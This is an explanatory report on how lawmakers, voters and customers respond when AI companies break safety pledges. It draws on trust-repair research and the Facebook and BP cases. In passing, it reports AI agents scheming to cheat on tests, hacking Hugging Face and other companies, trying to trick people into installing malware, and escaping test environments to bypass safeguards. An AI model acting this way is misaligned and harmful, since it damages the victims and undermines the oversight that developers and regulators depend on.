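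By that test, the clearest reactions in September 2026 were mostly to incidents. On 3 September, the main sponsors of state laws on frontier AI issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) through the New York State Assembly. They said that recent reports had thrown the question of how to protect the public "into sharp relief", and listed reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

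US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI that month over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The disclosure therefore can't have prompted it, but that doesn't mean a broken pledge did.

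The FTC is the American body best placed to treat a broken promise as an offence in itself. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought cases against businesses that broke their published privacy promises. A company could therefore face legal action over a deceptive safety pledge even if it had no legal duty to make one. But the FTC would have to show that the promise misled customers in a way that mattered to them, which would be difficult if they had never read it or if the company had reserved the right to change it.

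In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists, The Straits Times reported. People can support the bill, or regulation in general, without distrusting any particular company.

In 2025, a group of British parliamentarians wrote to Google, accusing it of breaking its Seoul commitments. The letter embarrassed the company but imposed no penalty.

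Incidents may get a stronger response than withdrawn pledges because lawmakers can easily see that something went wrong. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, and it had reported the intrusion to the authorities before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. A lawmaker who objects to a withdrawn pledge first has to explain what the company promised, whether it was free to change its mind and what harm followed.

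An incident can also draw attention to a pledge that few people had noticed. OpenAI has promised that if a model reaches a risk level it calls "critical", it will pause development until it can build better controls. According to Nolan, several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have shown that a model had reached that level, though OpenAI had not confirmed this by late July. In August, the company halted training of its latest models for two weeks. An inquiry into the breach could reasonably ask whether the pledge required that pause and whether two weeks was enough. Lawmakers who took notice because of the hacking could then judge OpenAI against its pledge.

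### Who could make a breach expensive

| Group | What it can see | What it can do | What it did in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Much of what happens in their own teams | Resign, warn the public or refuse a job | Signed letters about secrecy and the pace of AI. Coxon resigned over the race between companies. |
| Investors | Financial records and whatever the company shows them about safety | Withhold money, vote or sue | Negotiated with Anthropic over a possible $350 billion valuation before it withdrew its pledge |
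| Customers | The product and the published policies | Cancel or switch | More than doubled Anthropic's revenue run rate across the withdrawal |
| Lawmakers | Published documents, and records or testimony they can demand | Investigate and pass binding laws | Responded mainly to hacking incidents, with one complaint to Google about a pledge |

The people most likely to know about a broken pledge can rarely punish it. An engineer may know that a company skipped a promised test but can't fine it, while a lawmaker who can demand the records may not know there is anything to look for. The anonymous channel to regulators that Hilton and colleagues proposed would help, particularly if the law also protected employees who reported broken pledges that weren't illegal.

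## Do unkept government promises and failed company pledges reduce trust in regulators?

Experiments on election pledges show that people can lose trust in a government when they learn it has broken a promise. It is unclear whether this has happened with AI. In the United States, confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has fallen since 2024, but only among Democrats, and after a Republican became president. There is no direct evidence on whether people blame a government when companies break pledges it obtained from them. Voluntary pledges may also make people press less hard for a law while companies seem to be dealing with the problem.

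### Britain's promise of binding rules

In its 2024 general election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After winning, it said only that it would "seek to" establish suitable legislation in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass. The government's September 2026 update on its AI work listed no bill on frontier AI.

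On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Five days later, the minister responsible for AI made new promises, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026).

The government then tried a quicker route. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that ministers proposed adding to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require the companies to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. A developer could be covered if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objected that MPs would probably have one day to scrutinise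 the clause.

Smith also warned that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and that companies might delay releasing them in Britain if its rules became burdensome. This risk may partly explain the government's hesitation. GovAI found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law when GovAI did this research, so something other than such a law must have caused the British delays.

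In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry listed ten gaps in British safeguards. One was that the government has no legal power to demand access to models. Its AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation, so it may not see a model before release or hear about an incident. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company applies its own threshold and judges whether it has met it. The committee called for a dedicated law in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator with the power to halt dangerous training or block a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

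The prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not announce such a law when he spoke to senior members of parliament on 30 November. He conceded that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the official account published the next day, sets out his plan for an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the meantime, he "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible" and offered them independent evaluation. The cyber security bill had still not passed, and its official summary mentions data centres and essential services but not AI developers.

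Labour has not yet kept its promise, but it has not clearly broken it either, because it never set a date and this parliament can last until 2029. Voters therefore have to decide for themselves how long to wait. If the proposed clause becomes law, ministers could say they have kept the promise because AI companies would face binding requirements. Critics could answer that a power to intervene in a cyber security law meets the wording of the promise but not its purpose.

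### An American order and a European law

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that included a binding requirement for developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it, so to his own voters he was keeping a promise.

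Biden's White House called the companies' 2023 commitments a bridge to government action, but Trump never promised to continue in that direction. When six executives signed the White House accord in September 2026, they agreed to voluntary measures "in lieu of new federal rules", according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A new government openly dropped the earlier plan, so neither president broke his own word. Still, anyone who accepted voluntary commitments in 2023 because they expected federal regulation to follow did not get it.

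The European Union postponed part of its 2024 AI Act before that part took effect. Most duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were to begin on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, but it also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

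The delay was not a broken pledge, because legislators changed the law publicly and through the legislative process, and companies will have to obey the new dates unless legislators change them again. The delay could still reduce trust. A company that had spent money to be ready by August gained nothing over a competitor that had waited, and both now have some reason to doubt the next deadline. People who expected protection from unfair hiring algorithms in 2026 will also have to wait.

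### How voters react to broken election promises

In *Asymmetric Accountability*, political scientists Naurin, Soroka and Markwat (2019) tested how people respond when a government keeps or breaks its election pledges. They showed real pledges to participants in two online survey experiments, one with 13,000 people at the beginning of a government's term and one with 10,000 in the middle. Broken pledges often affected people's opinion of the government more than kept ones did.

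Keeping a pledge could even reduce a government's overall support. People who had never supported the government sometimes disliked what it had promised, and their opinion of it fell by more than its supporters' opinion rose. Suppose 40% of voters support the government and 60% don't. If it keeps a divisive promise, its rating might rise by 2 points among supporters and fall by 3 points among the rest. Its average rating would fall by 1 point (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1).

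Regulating AI is probably less divisive than most election promises. In a Quinnipiac University poll in late September 2026, 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI, Claims Journal reported. A government that kept a promise to regulate might therefore alienate few voters. But if voters punish broken promises more than they reward kept ones, a cautious politician will still prefer to promise little, or only to "seek to" legislate.

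*Do Election Pledges Matter?* measured trust in the government, rather than opinion of it, in an experiment that surveyed 841 people twice and included a control group that read nothing about pledges being kept or broken. Trust fell among people who read about broken pledges and rose among those who read about kept ones. At least part of this effect appeared only among people already satisfied with the government's performance. People who expected nothing from the government may have had little trust to lose, as with AI companies.

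Markwat's thesis, *Pledge-based accountability*, concludes that most voters don't want governments to break promises, but care even more that government decisions match their own preferences. A voter who wants AI regulation would then dislike Trump's reliance on voluntary measures even though he never promised anything else, while one who opposes regulation might welcome Labour's delay.

In experiments in Finland and Germany, voters were also more accepting of an unkept pledge when features of a party or its coalition had made the pledge harder to keep. Labour governs alone with a large majority, so it can't blame a coalition partner for the missing AI bill. It could more plausibly blame the difficulty of regulating foreign companies or the need for international agreement.

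None of these experiments was about AI. All the participants had also just read about the pledges, whereas few British voters probably remember what Labour's manifesto said about frontier AI.

### Confidence in government depends on who governs

The best evidence on trust in AI regulators comes from Pew surveys in August 2024 and February 2026. Pew asked Americans how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively". Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence rose from 62% to 67% overall. The share fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats.

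Partisanship is the obvious explanation. *The influence of partisanship on assessments of promise fulfillment and accountability* notes that voters change their views when they get new information, but seem to let partisanship influence how they rate elected officials. The government changed from Democratic to Republican between the surveys, so Democrats had a reason to lose confidence in it whatever it did about AI.

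A rough calculation suggests that this may not be the full explanation. The last column of the table shows what the result would be if the change of president had simply led each party to feel in 2026 as the other had in 2024.

| Little or no confidence in US regulation of AI | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 if the parties had swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | 54% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | 70% |
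| All adults | 62% | 67% | 62% |

Both parties were less confident in 2026 than a straight swap would predict, Republicans by 7 points and Democrats by 4. The extra distrust could come from the government's reliance on voluntary measures, growing fear of AI, or a general loss of confidence in government. The calculation also assumes that both parties react to power in the same way, but Republicans may be more sceptical of regulation even when their own party is in charge. So the figures are compatible with some loss of trust over policy, but they don't establish it.

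Like Pew's figures on companies, the interviews predate Anthropic's withdrawal, OpenAI's hacking incident and the accord. Trump had revoked Biden's order a year before the interviews, so the revocation could have contributed to the 67%.

Companies' broken pledges explain the figures less well. If they were the main cause, people should have lost confidence in the companies at least as much as in the government. Instead, the share of all Americans with little or no confidence in companies did not change, and among Democrats it rose by 6 points, compared with 20 points for the government. Some people may blame the government for accepting promises it couldn't enforce, but these surveys can't identify them.

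An experiment could test whether people hold the government responsible when a company breaks a safety promise that the government invited it to make. Researchers would tell one group that a company had broken such a promise, a second group that the company had broken the same promise after making it on its own, and a third group that a company had kept a promise made at the government's invitation. If trust in the government was lowest in the first group, people would be holding it responsible for the broken promise.

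The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is confident that trust has already suffered in Britain, but it blames incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It is also referring to trust in AI itself rather than in regulators. People who distrust the technology may think worse of the officials who failed to control it, or they may want those officials to have more power.

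### Do voluntary pledges weaken the demand for law?

A company may hope that a voluntary promise will persuade people that a law is unnecessary. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether this works through experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, all of whom might demand stricter laws. The experiments concerned voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies agree to limit their own pollution or other harm.

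Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher regulation, even activists and officials, who presumably know more than most voters about what such programmes achieve. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

If AI works in the same way, the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Seoul commitments were well suited to forestalling a law, whether or not anyone intended that, because they included most of the leading Western developers. The 2026 accord might be less effective at this because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, and a politician who wanted a law could point to their absence.

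In two other American studies, however, announcements that companies had changed their practices sometimes increased public support for laws requiring those practices, depending on people's politics. After such an announcement, people may believe the problem is under control, or they may learn of a problem they hadn't considered and see that a remedy is affordable. An AI company's promise of outside testing could have either effect, and researchers would have to test which is stronger.

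Pledges that make a law less likely to pass can leave the public less safe, even if companies keep some of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would prevent 100 accidents and has a 60% chance of passing if companies promise nothing. On average, 60 accidents are prevented. Now suppose companies make pledges that would prevent 40 accidents if no law passes, and the pledges cut the law's chance of passing to 30%. If companies keep all the pledges, the average is 58 (30 from the law, plus 28 from the pledges in the 70% of cases without one). If they keep only half, it falls to 44. In this example, the pledges would have to prevent about 43% as many accidents as the law to bring the average back to 60.

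Pledges can be worthwhile with other figures, for instance if a law has almost no chance of passing. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the Review of Economic Studies, models how self-regulation interacts with boycotts and public regulation. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Delay may do more harm in AI than in most industries, because a law that arrives two years late could apply to much more dangerous models than the ones that prompted it.

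Malhotra and colleagues studied the effect of joining a voluntary programme, but their main finding doesn't cover what happens after companies break its rules. If people had stopped asking for a law because they thought the problem was under control, a visible breach should change their minds. The British committee's response in 2026 is consistent with this, since lawmakers listened to developers' assurances and still asked for a law after a summer of hacking incidents. But an unnoticed breach would change nobody's mind, so weak voluntary promises that outsiders can't check could delay a law for longer than clear promises that companies visibly break.

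High support for AI regulation does not disprove pre-emption either, because support might have been higher without the pledges. The Quinnipiac poll offers a useful baseline because its interviews with 1,202 adults ended on 27 September, two days before the accord. If the same questions later showed less demand for rules, the accord would be one possible explanation, though an experiment would be better evidence. Pledges may also affect politicians more than public opinion. A president who prefers not to regulate can cite a signed accord as a reason, even if 91% of the public wants guardrails.

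### Whom people want to regulate AI

People want AI regulated but are much less certain who should do it. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Participants repeatedly chose between two proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

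People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, and about 3 points more likely if a government wrote the rules. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States clearly preferred government rules, while those in India and South Africa showed no clear preference and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. For AI at work, people had no clear preference between governments and firms. Even the less popular kinds of proposal averaged above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which suggests that many people would accept rules written by companies if they had no better option.

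The experiment did not cover frontier safety, where a failure could harm people far from the company or its customers. Support for government might be stronger there, just as it was stronger for policing and war than for the workplace. The experiment also did not cover enforcement, although a company-written rule that a court enforces is very different from a pledge that the company can rewrite.

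Sargent and colleagues' 2,000 American respondents preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to oversight by their own government, another country's government or a private company, and to no oversight at all. Lundgren and Tallberg's American participants preferred government to firms and had no clear preference between national and international rules. These results may be compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not offer a partnership. People who prefer a government to a company might like a mixture of the two even more, perhaps because each could monitor the other.

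Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports an online survey of 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026, which found no consensus on who should monitor AI safety. The most popular answer, at 23%, was a federal agency similar to the one that approves medicines. An industry coalition got 18% and an international board of industry experts 13%, while 20% weren't sure. People who use AI every day were the most willing to leave monitoring to the industry, with 29% choosing the coalition, yet 78% of them also supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model could be evaluated more carefully.

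The accord of September 2026 combines company controls with outside auditors, but gives the government little role in either. Judging by these surveys, Americans would probably prefer more public involvement, although they might disagree about whether it should come through a federal agency, a partnership or an international body.

### Wanting rules from a government you distrust

Two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence that their government can regulate AI effectively, and about nine in ten want guardrails, so many people must hold both views. Some of them distrust companies even more than the government, but the averages show the opposite. Pew found less confidence in the government's regulation of AI than in companies' responsible use of it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, based on a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, likewise found slightly less trust in governments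 (3.09 on a seven-point scale) than in companies (3.42).

The same respondents tended to agree that governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively, with an average of 4.79. They could evidently doubt a government's intentions and still think it could make companies obey. A government can fine a company or stop it from selling a product, which a company's own safety team can't do to a competitor, however good its intentions.

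Fear of AI also predicts support for regulation much better than trust in government does. In the 2023 survey, Bullock and his co-authors compared respondents using standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. Among otherwise similar respondents, those who saw AI as one standard deviation riskier were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing its development. The equivalent figure for trust in government was 0.16, or 0.08 when the researchers used only the direct question about trust and left out the two about governments' power to regulate.

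Without those adjustments, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support a slowdown. They also tended to trust companies and to see AI as less dangerous, so they had less reason to want restrictions. Trust in government went with more support for a slowdown only when the researchers compared people with similar trust in companies and AI. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that trust caused this support.

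Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and agreement that AI needs regulation, although people who saw AI as risky agreed more. Their result looks different from the American one, but they asked about regulation in general, while Bullock and his co-authors asked about slowdowns and bans. Someone might want basic rules from almost any government but trust only a good one to decide which technologies to ban. In both studies, perceived risk mattered more than trust in government.

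People can reasonably support a regulator they don't trust. Suppose a woman thinks a regulator would catch only three in every ten dangerous models. She has little confidence in it, but she would still prefer it to a system that catches one. The more harm she expects from a dangerous model, the more she values those two extra catches. A well-publicised failure could lower her trust in the regulator and still leave her wanting a stronger one.

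A law can also reduce how much people have to trust the current government. Someone who expects ministers to be lazy or too friendly with AI companies might want a law that requires companies to publish test results, protects employees who report problems and lets people sue for harm. Courts, journalists and later governments could use those rules even if the ministers who passed them lost interest. A Democrat who distrusts the Trump administration could support a federal AI law for this reason and expect a future president to enforce it better.

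How a government writes the law therefore matters to people who distrust it. The clause that Smith criticised would give British ministers wide discretion over AI companies, so its value would depend heavily on who held office. The committee proposed that ministers answerable to parliament decide which risks are acceptable and that a separate regulator enforce the resulting rules. Someone who had given up on Labour's 2024 promise could still support that arrangement, because it would rely less on any one government keeping its word.

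## What makes a loss of trust last, and what lets it recover?

In an experiment with money at stake, people regained trust in someone who had treated them badly after seeing enough good behaviour, but they did so much more slowly if that person had also lied to them. Companies that break safety pledges may face the same slow recovery, because a broken pledge can look very much like a lie. The evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. Facebook gained users even after surveys found that few people still believed in its commitment to privacy, so companies can evidently keep most of their customers without regaining trust. BP's green advertising seems to have softened the reaction to its 2010 oil spill. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI has regained any trust since its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

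### A partner who lies

In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played a game for money. In each round, a player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return, so the player gained by passing only if the partner returned more than $6.

The partner was fictitious. It returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Half of the players received a handwritten note before each of the first two rounds, promising that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, players received a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both or neither. The partner returned the same amounts to every player, so any difference between the groups came from the notes.

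The table shows by how many percentage points the notes changed the share of players who passed their money, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the early lies, with no later note | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
| Effect of the new promise if the partner had not lied | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Effect of the new promise if the partner had lied | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |

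In round 3, after the partner had kept everything twice, players were equally wary whether or not it had lied. Once the partner started returning money, players who had only been treated badly soon began passing again, while many of those who had also been lied to did not. After three honest rounds, the lies still reduced the share who passed by 36 percentage points.

Schweitzer and colleagues have much stronger evidence for a slow recovery of trust after deception than for their conclusion that it never fully recovers. That conclusion depends on extending the trend beyond the game's seven rounds, and the long-run estimate of a 37-point gap is so imprecise that the true gap could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

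When the partner hadn't lied, the new promise raised the share of players who passed money by 58 percentage points before the partner had returned any. The effect then faded, because players who had received no promise saw the same good conduct and caught up. After a lie, the same promise raised the share by only 7 points at first.

Keeping the new promise improved the partner's reputation. In a questionnaire after the last round, players who had not been lied to rated the partner's trustworthiness at 4.77 out of 7 if it had made and kept the promise, and 3.48 if it had behaved identically without one. Among players who had been lied to, the ratings were 2.65 and 2.21, so the kept promise raised their rating by about a third as much.

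The apology had no measurable effect on whether players recovered their trust. It admitted fault and expressed regret but did not include an explanation or an offer of compensation, so a fuller apology might have worked better.

By the researchers' calculations, a partner who lied earned about $4 more per round in the first two rounds and $2 to $3 less in each later one, so a liar would gain overall only if the relationship ended soon. A developer that expects its next model to put it far ahead of everyone else might think the later rounds don't matter. Patell and Guest describe this temptation in their work on restraint.

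A broken safety pledge resembles the lies in this game because someone makes a statement and then acts against it. However, the partner broke its word within minutes, while a company may make a pledge sincerely and abandon it two years later. The partner also broke its word twice, the second time after promising in a second note that it would "really" return the money this time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lying from the effect of lying repeatedly. A company that openly withdraws a pledge before acting against it would probably lose less trust than this partner did.

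In another respect the game made recovery unusually easy. Players who kept their money still learned what their partner would have returned, so they could see good behaviour without taking a risk. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recovery. With AI pledges, outsiders often can't see the good conduct, and the earlier worked example suggests that a developer regains credibility slowly if it merely announces that it has complied.

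### When an apology helps

People react to an apology differently depending on what they think went wrong. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to imagine they were hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that, according to her former colleagues, she had understated a client's income on a tax return.

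In one version, the colleagues said the applicant hadn't known the tax rules. This is a competence violation, a failure that people attribute to inability. In the other, they said she had done it on purpose. This is an integrity violation, which people attribute to dishonesty or lack of principle. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

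In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same interviews and then read an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. The table shows how likely students were to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7. It leaves out the cases in which the ruling cleared her.

| Accusation | Evidence | She apologised | She denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | None | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose | None | 3.57 | 4.45 |
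| Didn't know the rules | Found guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Did it on purpose | Found guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |

When there was no proof of guilt, an apology worked slightly better than a denial after an alleged mistake, but clearly worse after alleged dishonesty. When there was proof, students were much more willing to hire an applicant who had apologised than one who had denied the accusation, whether it was of a mistake or of dishonesty.

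Kim and colleagues explain the first result by how people judge skill and honesty. A good performance is strong evidence of skill because an unskilled person couldn't have managed it, while anyone can have a bad day. Good behaviour is little evidence of honesty, because dishonest people often behave honestly when it pays, but people assume that an honest person would never cheat. Someone who admits to a mistake can therefore make up for it later with good work, while an admission of cheating remains evidence of dishonesty even if the person behaves well afterwards.

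Neither response restored trust completely. In a pilot study with 71 students, an accusation of a mistake lowered the likelihood of hiring from 5.28 to 3.26, and an accusation of dishonesty lowered it from 4.84 to 2.00. The comparison with the main experiment is rough because the two studies used different people, but it suggests that an apology for a mistake recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss, and an apology for dishonesty a little over half.

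Experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found that denial can do less damage than an apology when the charge is dishonesty. Professional advice to companies depends less on the charge. Fuoli et al. note that crisis communication researchers have generally regarded an apology as the best way to restore a company's image.

Which of these results applies to an AI company depends on whether outsiders can check that it kept its pledge. Anthropic could hardly deny that it had dropped its promise to pause, because anyone can read the old policy. A false denial would have left it in the same position as the applicant found guilty after denying everything. But a company that breaks a promise to restrict access to its model weights may reasonably expect that no one will ever prove it. It then has a reason to deny the breach, at least if people would see the breach as dishonest.

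Getting caught might not deter such a company enough. When the ruling confirmed that the applicant had cheated on purpose, students rated her integrity about the same whether she had confessed (2.63) or lied about it (2.72), though they were less willing to hire her if she had lied. Kim and colleagues think managers may need to create stronger incentives to tell the truth. Outsiders who want AI companies to admit breaches might consider doing the same, since a company has little reason to admit another breach if people thought no better of its character for admitting the first.

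### Couldn't or wouldn't?

The applicant's tax return was equally wrong in every version of the experiment, and only the explanation for the error changed. A withdrawn safety pledge is similar because people can see the same withdrawal as a competence violation or an integrity violation.

Suppose a company promised thirty days of outside testing but released a model after ten. If the outside experts had no staff available, most people would blame poor planning. If the company shortened the tests to beat a competitor's launch, most people would say it had broken its promise for money. The public may know only that the tests lasted ten days, and the company has a reason to blame the staff shortage.

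When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it cited the difficulty of security, which concerns ability, and competition, which concerns priorities.

The first explanation, that the company couldn't build the safeguards, can't excuse breaking a pledge to pause, because the pledge was a promise about what the company would do in that situation. A critic can accept everything Anthropic says about the difficulty of security and still ask why it didn't remain committed to pausing. Anthropic has to answer by pointing to competition, and whether people see that as prudent or unprincipled will depend largely on whether they think its continuing to compete is good for everyone else.

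Saying it was unable to keep a pledge doesn't fully protect a company's reputation for honesty. In the pilot study, the accusation that the applicant didn't know the tax rules also lowered ratings of her integrity, from 5.32 to 3.51, though Kim and colleagues suspect this was partly because students were waiting to hear more. In the earlier experiments on corporate hypocrisy, people saw companies as hypocritical even when they merely fell short of their own goals.

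### What organisations can do

A company has more ways to repair trust than a job applicant, such as replacing its managers, rewriting its rules and paying compensation. But its staff often know when its explanation is false. In *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, Gillespie and Dietz (2009) proposed a theory of how an organisation can regain its employees' trust after a serious failure. They based it on experiments and well-known disasters but did not test it.

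They argue that to regain trust, an organisation has to prevent a repeat by imposing controls, removing incentives to misbehave and punishing those responsible. In their view, it also has to show that it is trustworthy, for example by apologising, compensating victims and meeting new commitments. They expect controls to matter more after a failure of integrity, because people discount displays of honesty from someone they think is dishonest. On this theory, a developer that people believe broke a pledge on purpose would regain more trust by accepting a constraint than by publishing a statement of its values.

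Their process has four stages. The organisation first acknowledges the failure, expresses regret and stops anything that is obviously still dangerous. It then investigates the causes, makes reforms and, ideally, checks whether the reforms worked. Haste can be as harmful as delay, because a rushed investigation may blame the wrong thing. After the fire at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the first explanation was mistakes by individual employees, but the official investigation found management lapses, poor maintenance and unclear responsibilities.

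Gillespie and Dietz also argue that reforms must be consistent with each other. If a company trained its staff in safety but still awarded bonuses entirely for launching products on time, employees would notice the inconsistency. An AI developer would have the same problem if it published a stricter safety framework while its safety team still couldn't get chips.

They hold that only an organisation's internal faults contribute directly to its failure, because competitors face the same outside pressures and don't all fail. They therefore expect an apology that accepts responsibility to work better than one that blames circumstances, such as competition. This is a little unfair to a company whose competitors really would exploit its restraint. Their reasoning is also less convincing when several AI developers weaken the same kind of promise within a few months, since few competitors are left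 to show that it could have been kept.

The theory concerns employees, who can compare what a company says with what they see at work. Members of the public mostly can't, so they may be easier both to reassure and to mislead. *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, by Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, provides some evidence from a real company. It is a case study of how a British utility that had manipulated data used open investigations, accurate explanations, apologies, penance and reform of the whole organisation. But a study of one company can't show how much trust would have returned without these measures.

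### Facebook: less trust and more users

Facebook is a useful case because it was accused more than once of breaking its privacy promises. In 2011 it settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The settlement, finalized in 2012, barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy and required regular outside assessments for twenty years.

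In March 2018 journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In privacy surveys by the Ponemon Institute, the share of Facebook users who thought the company was committed to protecting their personal information fell from 79% in 2017 to 28% in April 2018.

Facebook's own figures show no comparable fall in use. About 1.40 billion people used it on an average day in December 2017, and 1.66 billion in December 2019. These totals could hide some departures, because much of the growth came from outside North America and Europe, where the scandal got most attention, but there was clearly no mass exit. People who no longer trusted the company still had a strong reason to stay, because they couldn't simply move their friends and family to a rival.

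The Cambridge Analytica case also shows how outside checks can fail. An assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017 found Facebook's privacy controls effective, although Facebook had learned about the misuse of data in December 2015. An AI developer could similarly satisfy an assessor who examines its written procedures but misses, or is never told about, an important incident.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the earlier settlement. It could do so because the settlement had made the company's promises part of a legal order. No AI safety pledge in this account is part of such an order. The Ponemon surveys were conducted too soon after the scandal to show whether the fine, or anything else, later restored trust.

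### BP: a reputation that worked like insurance

From 2000 to 2008, BP ran an advertising campaign called "Beyond Petroleum". By 2008, a third of respondents in one survey considered BP a green brand, and they ranked it the greenest of the big oil companies. In April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and released more than 200 million gallons of oil. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors, and found that many of their riskier decisions had saved time and money.

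Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, found that the reaction to BP's oil spill was milder where the company had advertised more. Based on the experiments on corporate hypocrisy, one would have expected an especially severe reaction, because BP had advertised its care for the environment before it caused the spill.

They compared BP petrol stations with other stations before and after the spill. In the first month, prices at BP stations fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, possibly as much as 18% of the usual profit margin. Sales fell by 4.2% among drivers who pay with a particular company fuel card. The average price fall from May to September was only 1.1 cents. If each month counts equally, prices were down by only about 0.7 cents in the last four months ((5 × 1.1 − 2.9) ÷ 4 = 0.65), so most of the penalty had gone before the well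 was permanently sealed.

Places with more BP advertising might have differed in other ways, such as having more loyal customers. To account for this, Barrage and colleagues used the dates of elections. Political campaigns crowd out other advertisers, so BP advertised less in cities with more elections, for reasons unrelated to local opinion of BP. The protective effect remained, and it was stronger in places with more hybrid cars and more support for environmental organisations, where one might have expected people to feel most betrayed.

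BP's share of petrol stations also fell by about 6% in places where it had advertised little, perhaps because station owners changed brands. The evidence for this longer-term effect is weaker.

One explanation is that the advertising led people to believe BP was careful, which made them more likely to see the spill as bad luck. In the terms of the hiring experiment, the campaign may have led people to see a competence violation, or no violation, where they might have seen an integrity violation. Eric Chyn, one of the researchers, described the result to the American Economic Association as "a protective effect". The finding is worrying because it means a company may profit from advertising its concern for the environment without doing much to protect it.

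An AI developer could benefit in the same way from a general reputation for caring about safety. After an accident, people who think of it as the careful company may assume that any developer would have had the same accident. But BP's slogan, "Beyond Petroleum," is hard to break because the campaign promised nothing as specific as a threshold for pausing. People are less able to blame bad luck when a company drops a written commitment, so the BP result applies better to AI accidents than to withdrawn pledges.

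Petrol prices are also only indirect evidence of trust. Many drivers buy from whichever station is on their way to work, and may have a low opinion of the company. But switching is easier with petrol than with most products, and BP's sales still fell by only about 4%. AI companies probably face less risk of losing customers than BP did, particularly businesses that have built their software around one company's model.

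### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

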